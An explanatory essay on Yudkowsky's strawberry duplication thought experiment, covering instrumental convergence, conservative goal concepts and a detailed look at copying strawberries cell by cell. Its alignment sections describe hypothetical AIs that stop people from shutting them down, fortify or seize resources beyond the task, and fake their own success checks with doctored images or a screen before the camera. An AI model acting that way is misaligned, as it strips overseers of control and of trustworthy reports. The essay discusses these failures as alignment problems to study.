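# The Strawberry Duplication Task and Whether Transformative Tasks Need Unprecedented Outcomes

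## What is the strawberry duplication task?

The strawberry duplication task is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Someone tells a very capable AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and to do nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came up with the example because he wanted a task so hard that only a powerful AI could do it, and so plain that no one could blame a disaster on a disagreement about ethics.

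Yudkowsky gave an early statement of the task in February 2018 on the podcast of Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author. Harris had asked why Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics would not keep an AI safe. Yudkowsky replied that people who look for a cleverly worded rule are looking at the wrong part of the problem. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, he offers this order instead: "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." He said he "sometimes" puts the point this way, so the example is probably older than the interview, but it is uncertain where he first used it.

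A few sentences later, Yudkowsky added the plate, rephrasing the order as putting two identical strawberries on a plate "without destroying the whole damned universe". The words "do nothing else" do not occur in that passage. They come from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, who restated the task in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) to illustrate the difficulty of both directing and restraining an AI. Doing nothing else is a much stricter condition than not destroying the universe. An AI that seized a few laboratories and walled off the plate would not have destroyed the universe, but it would have done much more than place strawberries.

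Yudkowsky is probably also the source of a more famous example, the paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He told Harris that people tend to retell it wrongly, as a story about a factory owner who gives a foolish order. He was worried that competent researchers would try to give an AI a sensible goal and fail for technical reasons, leaving it with a worthless goal that nobody chose. His strawberry example illustrates the same worry, but starts with a goal someone might choose. The goal is harmless and easy to state, and he asks whether anyone knows how to make a powerful AI pursue it and stop there.

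### What each part of the wording does

The task is difficult because the two strawberries must be identical at the cellular level. Strawberries from one plant may look alike, but their cells differ in number, shape and position, and growers have no way to make them match. Yudkowsky said he included this requirement because it would force the AI to invent its own, quite sophisticated biotechnology. The task does not specify whether the AI should copy an existing strawberry or build both from scratch, and Yudkowsky did not say how closely two cells must resemble each other to count as the same.

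He did not explain "not molecular" either, but he did say that the task is very clearly physically possible, and the two remarks are presumably connected. The molecules inside a cell move and react constantly, so even if someone could build two strawberries that matched molecule for molecule, they would stop matching almost at once. The arrangement of whole cells changes far more slowly. Exempting the molecules therefore removes the objection that the task is impossible.

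Choosing strawberries, a subject with almost no moral content, let Yudkowsky discuss the technical side of alignment alone. He remarked that the order does not sound like a deep moral question or a trolley problem (in which a bystander to a runaway trolley must decide who dies). No one needs a theory of human flourishing to recognise two strawberries on a plate. He told Harris that the moral side of alignment matters at least as much as the technical side but is less difficult.

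### What could go wrong

Yudkowsky gave Harris three examples of what an AI might do on the way to the strawberries, each because it makes success easier or more certain:

- build further superintelligent AIs to help develop the technology;
- prevent people from shutting it down;
- put giant fortresses around the strawberries.

None of these requires malice or an interest in power for its own sake. An AI can't put strawberries on a plate if people have switched it off, so staying on serves the goal. The same is true of an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee or cure a disease. Many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals, a pattern Yudkowsky calls instrumental convergence.

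The fortress is the least obvious of the three, since by the time the AI builds it the strawberries are already there. The reasoning appears in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, with a cauldron in place of the plate. (Arbital was a website on which Yudkowsky and others explained problems in alignment.) Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Suppose that the outcome scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 if it is not. No outcome can score more than 1, so it looks as if the broomstick should stop once the cauldron is full. But suppose also that the broomstick always picks the policy with the highest expected score. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the expected score of a policy π is just the probability that it succeeds:

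E[U | π] = P(the cauldron is full | π)

That probability never quite reaches 1, because the broomstick's camera might be faulty or its memory might be wrong. Each extra bucket of water makes success very slightly more probable. So there is an endless series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, …, each more laborious than the last and with a higher expected score. The broomstick therefore keeps adding water, and the workshop floods.

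The reasoning in the cauldron example also gives an AI a reason to build a fortress around the plate. If the strawberries are safely on the plate with probability 0.999, thick walls and armed guards might raise that to 0.9999, and the scoring doesn't penalize them.

The remedy on Arbital is to change how the broomstick chooses a policy. It carries out the first policy it finds with an expected score of at least 0.95 and stops searching, so the job has an end. This is only a partial remedy, because flooding the whole workshop also meets the 0.95 threshold, as does filling the cauldron properly and then destroying the world. Other measures are needed to limit excess effort and damage.

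All of this supposes that the AI at least wants strawberries on a plate. Yudkowsky said that the three examples were only a small part of the problem, and that most of the difficulty lies in getting a sufficiently advanced AI to do any chosen thing at all. He argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans over a very long time for one result, the spread of their genes, yet humans have hundreds of smaller goals and no explicit goal of spreading their genes. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce some measured error. Yudkowsky expected that a system trained this way on some goal until it became generally intelligent would also end up wanting other things. He did not count AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess, as evidence against this, because it has no general model of the world and does not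 reflect on itself.

On these grounds Yudkowsky told Harris that getting two identical strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe is "already 90% of the work, if not 99%". That estimate applies to the looser condition of not destroying the universe, not to "do nothing else". He gave the figure in conversation, with no calculation behind it, and the analogy with natural selection draws on a single case. Unlike natural selection, engineers can watch what a network does and use foresight to change its training. Yudkowsky did not claim that the problem is insoluble, but he feared that solving it would take at least two years longer than building a careless version, and that somebody would finish the careless version first.

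### "Give me a strawberry"

Yudkowsky also used strawberries to illustrate a different, simpler problem that is easily confused with the duplication task. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* discusses how to tell an AI that the order "give me a strawberry" does not mean a plastic strawberry or a poisonous one. The AI would not need to invent anything to follow this order, since shops sell strawberries.

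This is a problem because the AI learns about strawberries through something like a webcam. A companion page, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes the chain of causes behind a training example, in which a farm grows the strawberry and a user carries it to a pedestal where the AI can see it. People want the AI to identify the fruit in that chain, not the picture at the end. In the page's example of failure, an AI whose goal concerns images that look like gloves could set up a realistic monitor in front of its own webcam and display a picture of a glove.

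In the duplication task, the AI can more or less be assumed to know what a strawberry is, and the main difficulty is inventing the technology while leaving everything else alone. The simpler problem of the AI misunderstanding a concept would remain, however. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of "identical" might tamper with the microscope images people use to compare the cells.

The AI's **goal concept** is its rule for what fulfils an order. In the discussion under the Arbital page, Yudkowsky defined a concept as something that sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, sharply or by degrees, and a goal concept as the set of states an agent tries to bring about. For the duplication task, the positive instances are the states in which two matching strawberries lie on the plate. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that it is hard to think clearly about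 such problems, or even to tell which are real, before someone says what a goal and a concept are inside an actual system. Yudkowsky answered that the questions make sense for idealised agents with unlimited computing power, but he granted that a separable goal is more elusive in a neural network trained by reinforcement. The term "goal concept" describes how a system would behave. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and they may have no single component that an engineer could read to find the goal concept.

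The same Arbital page sets aside the further problems of stopping the AI from mugging people for their strawberries and keeping side effects small. This division is convenient for breaking any order to an AI into separate problems.

| Part of an order | Meaning | In the strawberry duplication task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal state | The result that people ordered | Two strawberries on the plate, identical cell by cell |
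| Means | The way the AI brings it about | New biotechnology, or a set of newly built AIs |
| Side effects | Everything else that changes | Seized laboratories, escaped organisms, people with no way to switch the AI off |

These distinctions are not perfectly sharp, since a fortress built around the plate is a means for the AI but a side effect for anyone who lived on the site. They still separate novel results from novel methods, and a task can involve either without the other. Below, an **unprecedented outcome** is a goal state unlike any example that people gave the AI as acceptable, regardless of the method.

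### Limited orders and pivotal acts

A **task-directed AI** carries out an order like this one and then stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines it as an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities across many fields, that follows a series of orders from people, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of AI a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which independently pursues long-term goals in the world. A genie told to duplicate a strawberry would do so and then wait for the next order.

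The Arbital page lists several reasons why the genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during the work, and it needs only enough power to do the job. Its builders also have to describe only one job to it, which may be simpler than describing everything that people value. The page estimates that these advantages reduce the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that people who hold a powerful and obedient tool face a constant temptation to misuse it.

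Christiano doubted that the gain was worth having. In an exchange under the page, he argued that an AI that consults people on every medium- or long-term decision would be at a crippling disadvantage, and that an AI able to predict their instructions would be about as safe. Yudkowsky put the chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie at more than 50%, but gave some probability to the step from genie to sovereign adding only perhaps 1% to the difficulty. His main estimate seems inconsistent with what he told Harris. If the strawberries are 90% of the work, the rest adds only about a ninth to that work, which is hardly "a lot harder". He may have changed his mind or been speaking loosely, and in either case the percentages are better read as emphasis than as measurements.

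Yudkowsky's reason for building a genie, despite the difficulty, is that having it do one job once might be enough. A **transformative task** is one whose success would change the world on a large scale, and a **pivotal act** is a transformative task that decisively improves the odds of avoiding an AI catastrophe. Duplicating a strawberry is neither, because it leaves the world as exposed to dangerous AI as before. But in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky describes the AI he hopes for in similar terms. It need not hold exact human values or argue well about moral dilemmas, only carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" without too great a risk of mass death. The strawberry task looks like a rehearsal for such a task, requiring similar engineering but without the stakes.

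One proposal for making a genie safer is to give it a conservative goal concept, a simple rule that fits the examples people have approved and admits as little else as possible. In Arbital's example, an AI that has seen a number of burritos should make one well within the familiar range. Yudkowsky did not mention this idea when he described the strawberry task to Harris, so applying it there is an inference, though a natural one. This approach makes the AI safer by keeping it to results that people have already seen and accepted, but the reason for building it is to do something nobody has managed before. This raises the question of whether an AI held to familiar outcomes can do work that matters.

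## Would copying a strawberry cell by cell require new technology?

Yudkowsky meant the strawberry task to force an AI to invent biotechnology, but whether it does depends on how closely the cells have to match. Growers can already come close to producing two strawberries with the same kinds of cells, but nobody today can produce two in which each cell has a counterpart of the same size in the same place. Most of the difficulty lies in getting separate cells to form a living fruit, and the number of cells is a smaller obstacle.

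### What has to match

"Identical down to the cellular level" could mean at least four things. The numbers below are for a fairly large strawberry of 20 cm³.

| Reading | What someone would compare | Size of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same cell types | The kinds of cell in each part of the fruit | Perhaps a few dozen kinds |
| Same positions | The kind of cell at each point | About 3.3 million cells |
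| Same sizes and contacts | The shape of each cell and the cells it touches | About 20 million contacts, if each cell touches a dozen others |
| Same internal state | The activity of each gene in each cell | About 11 billion measurements |

The number of cell types depends on how finely biologists sort them. *Single-cell and spatial transcriptomics reveals the spatiotemporal trajectory of the small peptide*, a 2026 study of dragon fruit, sorted cells from the fruit's outer wall into 26 clusters by gene activity. A strawberry may have more or fewer. Two strawberries from one plant have roughly the same cell types in roughly the same regions. If a copy only had to match that closely, the task would need hardly any new technology, so Yudkowsky can't have meant that.

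Requiring each cell's internal state to match would be too strict. *Development of a single-cell atlas for woodland strawberry (Fragaria vesca) leaves* found an average of 3,344 active genes per cell, and multiplying that by 3.3 million cells gives the 11 billion in the table. But biologists measure gene activity by counting RNA molecules, and the order doesn't require molecules to match. At most, it requires the cells' states to match roughly, so that a living cell in one strawberry isn't paired with a dead one in the other.

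That leaves the cells' positions, sizes and contacts. The most natural reading is that every cell has a counterpart of the same type and nearly the same shape, in the same place and among the same neighbours. If only position had to match, a large cell in one strawberry could correspond to a small one in the other, and the two strawberries would hardly seem identical. A looser tolerance would make the task easier.

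### Why cloning the plant fails

Growers can easily produce two strawberry plants with the same genome by propagating them without seeds, but the fruits still won't match, partly because some parts of the fruit are not clones. As *The Role of Cytokinins during the Development of Strawberry Flowers and Receptacles* explains, the red flesh is the swollen tip of a stem, called the receptacle, and the true fruits are the achenes, the "seeds" on its surface. Each achene is a fertilised ovary with a seed inside. A medium strawberry has about 200 achenes, according to Cal Poly's *Test your strawberry anatomy skills, Part 2*. Each seed comes from a separate fertilisation, which normally produces a new combination of the parents' genes, so two medium strawberries from cloned plants carry about 400 embryos with different genomes.

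The cells of the flesh share a genome, which affects when they divide, how they grow and how they respond to their surroundings. Their arrangement results from this process and isn't listed in the genome. Cheng and Breen (1992), in *Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars*, found that in three varieties grown in a greenhouse, the number of cells grew exponentially for ten days after the flower opened, and division stopped by the fifteenth day. The cells then swelled to 12 times their volume at flowering. The achenes and the receptacle exchange signals throughout, and *Molecular mechanisms of plant hormones and sugars regulates strawberry fruit development* describes this exchange as essential for early growth and for the final size of the fruit. An achene that develops a little late can therefore alter the flesh beneath it.

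A crude model shows how strict the requirement is. Growing N cells from a single cell takes N − 1 divisions. Suppose that each division has a small probability ε of going differently in the two fruits, independently of the others. The chance that all of them match is

P = (1 − ε)^(N − 1) ≈ e^(−εN)

With 3.3 million cells and ε at one in a million, P is about 4%. The model leaves out the swelling after division and treats divisions as independent, although an early difference affects all the cells that descend from it. But it shows why growing many cloned strawberries is a hopeless way to get a matching pair. Plants don't need that precision, since a strawberry works equally well with its cells arranged slightly differently.

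### Counting the cells

In an earlier report, *Developmental Changes in Cellular Components of Fruit Size in Strawberry* (1991), Cheng and Breen describe using enzymes to dissolve the material that holds the receptacle's cells together, then counting the loose cells in a counting chamber. Ripe fruit of the smallest variety, at 3.8 grams, had 0.72 million cells on average, and fruit of the largest, at 15.6 grams, had 2.94 million. In all three varieties, the average cell had a volume of about 6 million cubic micrometres. A cube of that volume would be about 180 micrometres (0.18 millimetres) across, large enough to see with the naked eye.

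A strawberry of 20 cm³ has a volume of 2 × 10¹³ µm³, which gives

2 × 10¹³ ÷ (6 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.3 million cells

This estimate leaves out the achenes. A more recent measurement suggests it is, if anything, too high. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A new method for reconstructing the 3D shape of single cells*, measured cells from the ripe flesh of two other varieties and found average volumes of 6.7 and 9.7 million µm³, which would mean between 2 and 3 million cells in the same strawberry. The count depends heavily on cell width because a cell's volume grows with the cube of its width. If the cells were 100 µm across, the strawberry would have 20 million of them, and at 50 µm it would have 160 million.

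A machine that placed 1,000 cells a second would place 3.3 million in about 56 minutes and the 160 million small cells in less than two days. The order doesn't specify a variety, so a sensible builder would choose a small one. Two 3.8-gram strawberries have about 1.4 million cells in total, which the same machine would place in 24 minutes.

### Building a strawberry from separate cells

To copy an existing strawberry, a team would have to keep the original from changing, scan it, obtain the right cells, put them in place and keep them alive.

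The original starts to change as soon as someone picks it. *Regulation of fruit quality formation in strawberry* reports that picked strawberries lose water rapidly while their cell walls break down. The food writer Harold McGee says they keep for only a few days, even in cold storage. Ordinary freezing doesn't help, because it punctures the cell walls. The team could avoid the problem by building both strawberries from scratch, which the order allows. It could design a simple strawberry and build two side by side, so that both are finished at the same time.

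A scan would still be useful for checking the result. At a resolution of 1 µm, a 20 cm³ fruit has 2 × 10¹³ volume elements, or three-dimensional pixels. At one byte each, they would take up 20 terabytes, which is easy to store. An instrument that recorded 100 million elements a second would need about 56 hours. A resolution of 10 µm would cut the number of elements by a factor of 1,000 and still be enough to locate the middle of each cell. But it would blur the boundaries between cells, which are much thinner than 10 µm in similar fruit. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements of cell walls in apples and pears that average roughly 1 to 2 µm thick.

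The optics are a greater difficulty than the data. Zhang and colleagues explain that a confocal microscope, which scans a laser through a sample layer by layer, can't fully image cells that lie behind other cells, and that long exposure to the laser damages the tissue. X-ray micro-tomography, which combines X-ray images from many angles, can image the inside, but researchers use it on small blocks of fruit, and overlapping cells still hide parts of one another. Zhang and colleagues instead brushed cells loose from a piece of flesh, photographed each from three sides and reconstructed its shape on a computer. In a test on eight cells, four of them from strawberries, the average errors in the measured dimensions ranged from 1.7% to 6.3%. This method reproduces a cell's shape well but doesn't record where the cell was in the fruit.

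A team could also slice a strawberry thinly and photograph every slice, which reveals the deep cells but destroys the fruit. That might be enough to check a manufacturing process. If the team made a thousand pairs, sliced 999 of them and found the two strawberries in each pair identical, it could put the last pair on the plate with some confidence that they matched too.

Biologists' atlases of strawberry cells record gene expression, which helps a builder tell one kind of cell from another, but they don't come near a map of a whole fruit. The leaf atlas covers 15,039 cells from the uninfected sample, about one in 220 of the number in a 20 cm³ fruit, and the researchers had to break the cells open to read their RNA. The pitaya study covered between 5,571 and 7,670 cells in each of its three groups. *Strawberry atlas* (Odagiri, Thagun and colleagues, 2026) maps the woodland strawberry by tissue,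 not by individual cell. Its underlying data, *Gene expression data of Fragaria vesca* (2025), come from 233 sequencing libraries in nine tissue groups, including early and late fruit.

The team could then culture the cells it needs, but ripe fruit is a poor starting material. In experiments described on Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference site, pieces of red fruit had the lowest capacity to form callus, a mass of unspecialised cells, and cell lines from ripe fruit multiplied more slowly than lines from green fruit. The team would also have to turn the multiplied cells into the right types, and there has been some progress on this. *Ectopic Expression of FvVND4c Promotes Secondary Cell Wall Thickening and Flavonoid Accumulation* describes an experiment in which small discs of strawberry leaf were grown in a mixture of hormones. From the seventh day, ordinary leaf cells turned into xylem,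 the tissue that carries water. Ripe flesh has other cell types too, and each would need its own method.

The alternative is to take apart ripe strawberries and sort the cells into matching pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that 6% to 9% of the cells they brushed from fully ripe fruit had cracked, which a team could offset by starting with more fruit. Finding pairs is harder because the cells vary so much. In one variety, the average volume was 6.7 million µm³ with a standard deviation of 5.2 million, and the shapes were extremely irregular. With enough cells, a sorting machine might find close matches for most of them, but it would have to measure every cell in three dimensions without harming it, which seems to require only faster machines.

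Bioprinting, which deposits living cells in a chosen pattern, is the nearest existing technology for putting the cells in place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Inkjet and Related Printing Technologies for Plant Systems*. A typical thermal inkjet printer fires 1,000 to 5,000 droplets a second, which is fast enough, but its droplets hold only 2 to 180 picolitres, and a ripe strawberry cell has a volume of about 6,000 picolitres. One of the piezoelectric dispensers in the review, which push liquid out mechanically, makes droplets of at least 14,400 picolitres, large enough to hold a strawberry cell. At its top speed of 500 droplets a second, it would take just under two hours to dispense 3.3 million droplets, one per cell. However, no one printed live cells with that machine, so it is unknown how many strawberry cells would survive.

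Accuracy is also a problem, because small errors would add up over the roughly 150 layers of these cells in a 20 cm³ cube. If each layer settled 5 µm more in one copy than in the other, the top layers would end up 750 µm apart, or four cell widths. The printer would have to measure the soft tissue as it sank and adjust for the change.

So far, these are mostly problems of speed and precision, and engineers usually know how to work on those. Keeping the cells alive as a single fruit is different. Wang and colleagues report that printers have made structures a few centimetres in size from plant cells with more than 80% of the cells alive. That is an achievement for bioprinting but it falls far short of a match. If each cell independently has an 80% chance of surviving, the chance that one member of a pair lives and the other dies is

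2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

About a third of the positions would then hold a living cell in one strawberry and a dead cell in the other. Living cells are also a problem if they keep growing. The review describes carrot cells that grew for 35 days after printing and formed clusters, as the researchers intended. In a copied strawberry, such growth would ruin the cell-by-cell match.

The printed materials in the review are also mostly cells suspended in gel. A strawberry's cells press directly against one another, with small air pockets between them, and McGee explains that this pressure keeps the fruit in shape. Pectin in the cell walls helps bind neighbouring cells together, and placing a loose cell beside another doesn't recreate that bond. Because the cells push on each other, one that is slightly too full changes the shape of those around it. The copy would also need the strawberry's vessels,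 which run in a bundle from each achene to the core, as Strawberry Center's *Strawberry anatomy* (2025) shows in cross-section. To make them, the builder would have to join many separate cells into continuous tubes.

One possible approach is to print protoplasts, plant cells whose walls have been removed, and let them grow new walls against each other. Researchers can already print such cells. *Controlled delivery of phosphate to plants with optimized chemical and physical factors* describes printing protoplasts from the roots of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, and then testing their survival and division. But getting them to grow into firm, ripe flesh with every wall in a chosen place would require new science, not just a faster version of that experiment.

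### Growing the pair instead

A forum commenter who writes as faul_sname has proposed a way around the assembly problem, which is to grow the strawberries under such tight control that they come out the same. In outline, the project would have these steps:

1. Preserve the plate for decades or longer, since the order refers to a particular plate.
2. Obtain genetically identical fertilised ovules, for example by crossing two parents that each carry two identical copies of every gene.
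3. Learn to grow them into fruit away from the plant, as researchers have partly done with tomatoes.
4. Strip the genome down to the minimum that still makes a strawberry, and suit it to an environment with almost no variation, such as darkness, constant temperature and weightlessness.
5. Make the cells divide only on a signal, such as a flash of light.
6. Repeat and correct the process until it gives the same result every time, then grow two.

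Faul_sname guessed that this might take a thousand people a hundred years. On this view, the task requires solving a very large number of moderately hard problems, not finding a single brilliant insight. Much of what the researchers learned would apply only to one species, or even to a single genome.

Crossing two such parents gives offspring that all have the same genome, so the proposal could in principle remove the genetic differences between seeds. The step borrowed from tomatoes is weaker, because a tomato is a ripened ovary but the flesh of a strawberry is the tip of a stem. A strawberry ovary grown on its own should at best become an achene, so the team would have to culture the whole tip of the flower stalk with its ovaries attached.

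Stripping down the genome would also require knowing what the genes do. The cultivated strawberry has eight sets of chromosomes, and its gene catalogue is still being corrected. *Update of the octoploid strawberry genome annotation and gene regulatory network analysis* (2026) reports incomplete and inaccurate gene models in the catalogue for the variety 'Benihoppe' and provides a much improved version. The woodland strawberry would be easier because it has only two sets of chromosomes.

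Another commenter objected that the approach basically can't work because growth is chaotic. Small differences between the two fruits would multiply with each round of division, however constant the environment, so something would have to steer the cells as they grew. Faul_sname largely accepted this and suggested using light at precise points inside the fruit to trigger division and release growth hormone. Researchers would have to correct the size, shape and orientation of individual cells in response to what they observed. Faul_sname also expected the details of the plan to fail and better ideas to emerge along the way.

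Cell division in a strawberry ends within 15 days of flowering, so 3.3 million divisions would average fewer than three a second, although most would come near the end. A computer could issue steering commands far faster than that. But it would have to image each cell, deep inside living tissue, before the cell went wrong, and then aim light at it through all the cells in between. The microscopes that Zhang and colleagues describe can't do this for a whole fruit. Growing the strawberries avoids the problem of joining separate cells, since the plant does that by itself, but it makes imaging much harder than it is for a builder who only needs to check the finished product.

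Faul_sname is probably right that making a matched pair of strawberries doesn't depend on any single discovery. But the hundred-year figure is a guess, and the claim that the results would be useful only for one plant seems too strong. A stripped-down genome for one strawberry would have few other uses, but a method for watching and controlling every cell in a growing organ would interest people who want to grow human tissue.

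Scanning, sorting and placing the cells mostly requires large-scale engineering, but turning loose cells into firm flesh, or controlling every division inside a living fruit, requires new science. Either way, the task requires invention, as Yudkowsky intended. But if faul_sname is right, the inventions could come from a lot of patient laboratory work. The task would then require an AI that can do an enormous amount of research, but not necessarily one cleverer than the people who gave the order.

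## What would an AI with a conservative goal concept do with the request?

An AI that kept to familiar results would probably not make the two matching strawberries, at least if it judged them as a pair. Each strawberry would be ordinary, but the match between them would be unprecedented, and so would any method of producing it. The AI's response therefore depends on whether it compares the individual strawberries, the pair, or the method with the examples people have approved.

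### Narrow rules

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with numbers. Someone has a category in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it but 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

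The first rule is simple, but it accepts numbers very unlike the examples, such as −1 or 9⁹⁹⁹. The last rule is just a list, which makes it as narrow as possible but unable to accept anything new. A conservative goal concept lies between these extremes, though it isn't obvious where. The rule about primes is narrower than the rule about odd numbers from 3 to 19, since it leaves out 9 and 15. But a commenter on a related Arbital page doubted that four examples are enough to make "prime" a simple explanation.

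*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty with screwdrivers. Suppose people show an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. If its rule for what counts as a screwdriver is too simple, the AI might make an extremely tiny one because that takes fewer resources. If the rule is too narrow, the AI might accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it saw and report that it can't make any more. Taylor and colleagues wanted a rule between these extremes but weren't sure that "conservative concepts" form a natural category.

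The burrito example shows why the in-between rule would be useful. People show an AI five burritos and five other objects, then ask for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it has no reason to add "and not poisonous", since none of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. People could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might then avoid botulinum and not ricin. If they added ricin too, it might still not avoid radioactive iodine, so they would have to think of every poison in advance.

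A conservative goal concept starts from the approved burritos, none of which contained poison. A rule that covers those burritos and as little else as possible should exclude every poison, including those nobody listed, without needing a long list of forbidden examples.

Commenters on the Arbital article asked whether this is just a classifier that strongly avoids false positives, which here means accepting bad burritos. One suggested penalizing a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. But that penalty only applies to mistakes on examples the AI has seen. The rule "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven numbers above, so its penalty stays at zero even when multiplied by a hundred. A similar reply under the article was that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the AI needs to stay very close to the approved ones.

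As in the webcam problem, the AI has to apply its rule to the burrito rather than to a picture of it. Even a good conservative rule might have results people would hate. If the approved examples are smiling faces, a simple rule might lead an AI to fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces. With a conservative rule, it might accept only smiles on human heads, but it could still produce them by giving people heroin. Arbital presents conservatism as one safety measure among several.

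### Familiar methods

Conservative planning applies the same idea to how the AI reaches its goal. An AI could make a normal burrito by building microscopic machines that assemble it from raw materials. A conservative planner would buy the ingredients and cook them, since that is how people usually make burritos. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI watches human players walk around in a computer game and then has to move a box across a room. It can fly, but it chooses a plan that keeps it on the ground, as the players did.

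Conservative planning is useful when another safety measure has a loophole. Suppose an AI has to paint cars pink without causing large side effects, and it finds a plan that technically satisfies this condition but turns everything within reach into pink cars. That plan would involve steps like taking stars apart for materials. Nobody has approved a step like that before, so a conservative planner would not take it automatically.

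The AI's response to the strawberry task depends heavily on how strictly it follows this principle. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* has the AI cook the burrito "if the nanotechnology part wasn't especially necessary". On this wording, conservative planning is a preference that the AI can set aside when no familiar method works. Copying a strawberry cell by cell seems to require new technology, which the AI could invent if conservatism were only a preference but not if it were a strict limit.

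Yudkowsky later returned to the idea in his fiction. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he explained that he was writing a list of principles for building an AI that does one bounded job without destroying the world. The list appears in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* (corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). Its conservatism principle is that an AI shouldn't use a genetically engineered banana to solve a problem if an ordinary one will do. But Yudkowsky also warned against choosing the *least* surprising solution, because anything extreme in one respect may be strange in others, and a strange task ought to have a solution that is at least a little strange. The strawberry task is surely strange, so this principle would allow some novelty in the plan, though he gave no way to measure how much.

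### A simple model

A small model makes it easier to see where the strawberry task runs into trouble. It is a simplification for this purpose and doesn't come from Yudkowsky or Arbital. The AI accepts an outcome x if

p(φ(x)) ≥ τ

Here φ(x) is the list of features the AI compares, such as a burrito's size and ingredients. The function p measures how typical those features are, given the approved examples, and τ is the lowest typicality the AI will accept. The AI can carry out a request only if it accepts at least one of the outcomes that would fulfil it.

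The choice of φ matters as much as the threshold. The AI would reject a burrito containing botulinum as very atypical if φ includes chemical composition, but accept it if φ covers only appearance. Taylor and colleagues discuss a similar choice for an AI that has to put a sandwich in a room. The AI measures its success by how close φ of the current situation is to φ of one that certainly contained a sandwich. With a poor φ, a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale would count as complete success.

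An earlier proposal, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, measures how far a way of making burritos departs from the natural one. If b(x) is the probability that ordinary cooking produces burrito x, and f(x) is the probability that the new method does, then the "bits of unnaturalness" are

U = log₂ max f(x)/b(x)

where the maximum is over all burritos. If the new method simply reproduces a result that turns up naturally once in a million burritos, U is about 20 bits. The advantage of this measure is that it limits the harm. For any cost that can't be negative, the expected cost of the new method is at most 2^U times the expected cost of the natural one. A method with few bits of unnaturalness can't be much worse than ordinary cooking.

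Like the simpler model, the proposal could leave an AI unable to act. Every new way to make burritos produces some that the old ways almost never would, and most of these are harmless. An AI that insisted on a low U would reject the harmless ones along with the dangerous ones.

### Three ways to judge the strawberries

Suppose first that φ describes the size, colour, chemistry and cell arrangement of one strawberry at a time. The AI could pick any ordinary strawberry as a pattern and build two copies. Each copy would be as typical as the original, so the AI would accept both, and filling the order would require nothing unfamiliar. The requirement that the two match comes from the order and isn't part of the AI's concept of a good strawberry.

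Now suppose that φ describes the pair. A rough calculation shows how unusual a match would be. Imagine that each cell is in one of two equally likely states, independently of all the others. For a strawberry of 20 million cells, which is about right if the cells are 100 micrometres wide, the probability that a second strawberry matches the first in every position is

(1/2)^20,000,000 ≈ 10^−6,000,000

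In the terms of the burrito proposal, an AI that drew pairs from nature and kept only the matching ones would have 20 million bits of unnaturalness, compared with 20 for a one-in-a-million burrito. That would make the limit on harm too loose to be useful. Corresponding cells in two cloned strawberries would agree far more often than coin flips. But even if each pair of cells agreed 99.9% of the time, the chance of a complete match would be only about 10^−8,700.

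However, a tiny probability isn't enough to make the match stand out. In the coin-flip version, every particular pair of strawberries is equally improbable, whether or not the two match. An AI that compared a raw list of all 40 million cells would see nothing special about a matching pair. It would notice the match only if φ included the share of positions at which the two strawberries agree. Ordinary pairs would agree at about 50% of positions, almost never deviating by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point, while the pair on the plate would agree at 100%.

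*Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes the same problem with burritos, where a set can be much less natural than any burrito in it. Each burrito might be nearly typical, but a large enough number of them could together carry a dangerous message. This is a good reason to have the AI check collections as well as single objects, and an AI that does so will probably reject the strawberries.

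People could try to solve this by showing the AI other kinds of matching pairs, such as two prints of one photograph or two coins from the same mint, since no two strawberries match cell by cell. If φ recorded how closely the parts of a pair match, but not what the parts were made of, a matching pair of strawberries would have a precedent. But this would broaden the goal concept, and people would have to decide that the difference between a coin and a living fruit doesn't matter.

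The third possibility is that the AI judges its plan. People have never approved a plan that sorts millions of living cells and joins them into a fruit, or one that steers every cell division with light. Some steps would be familiar, since laboratories already culture plant cells and print them in droplets. If the AI checked each step separately, it might find most of them acceptable. But nobody knows how to turn loose cells into firm flesh, so at least one step would be new however finely the AI divided the plan.

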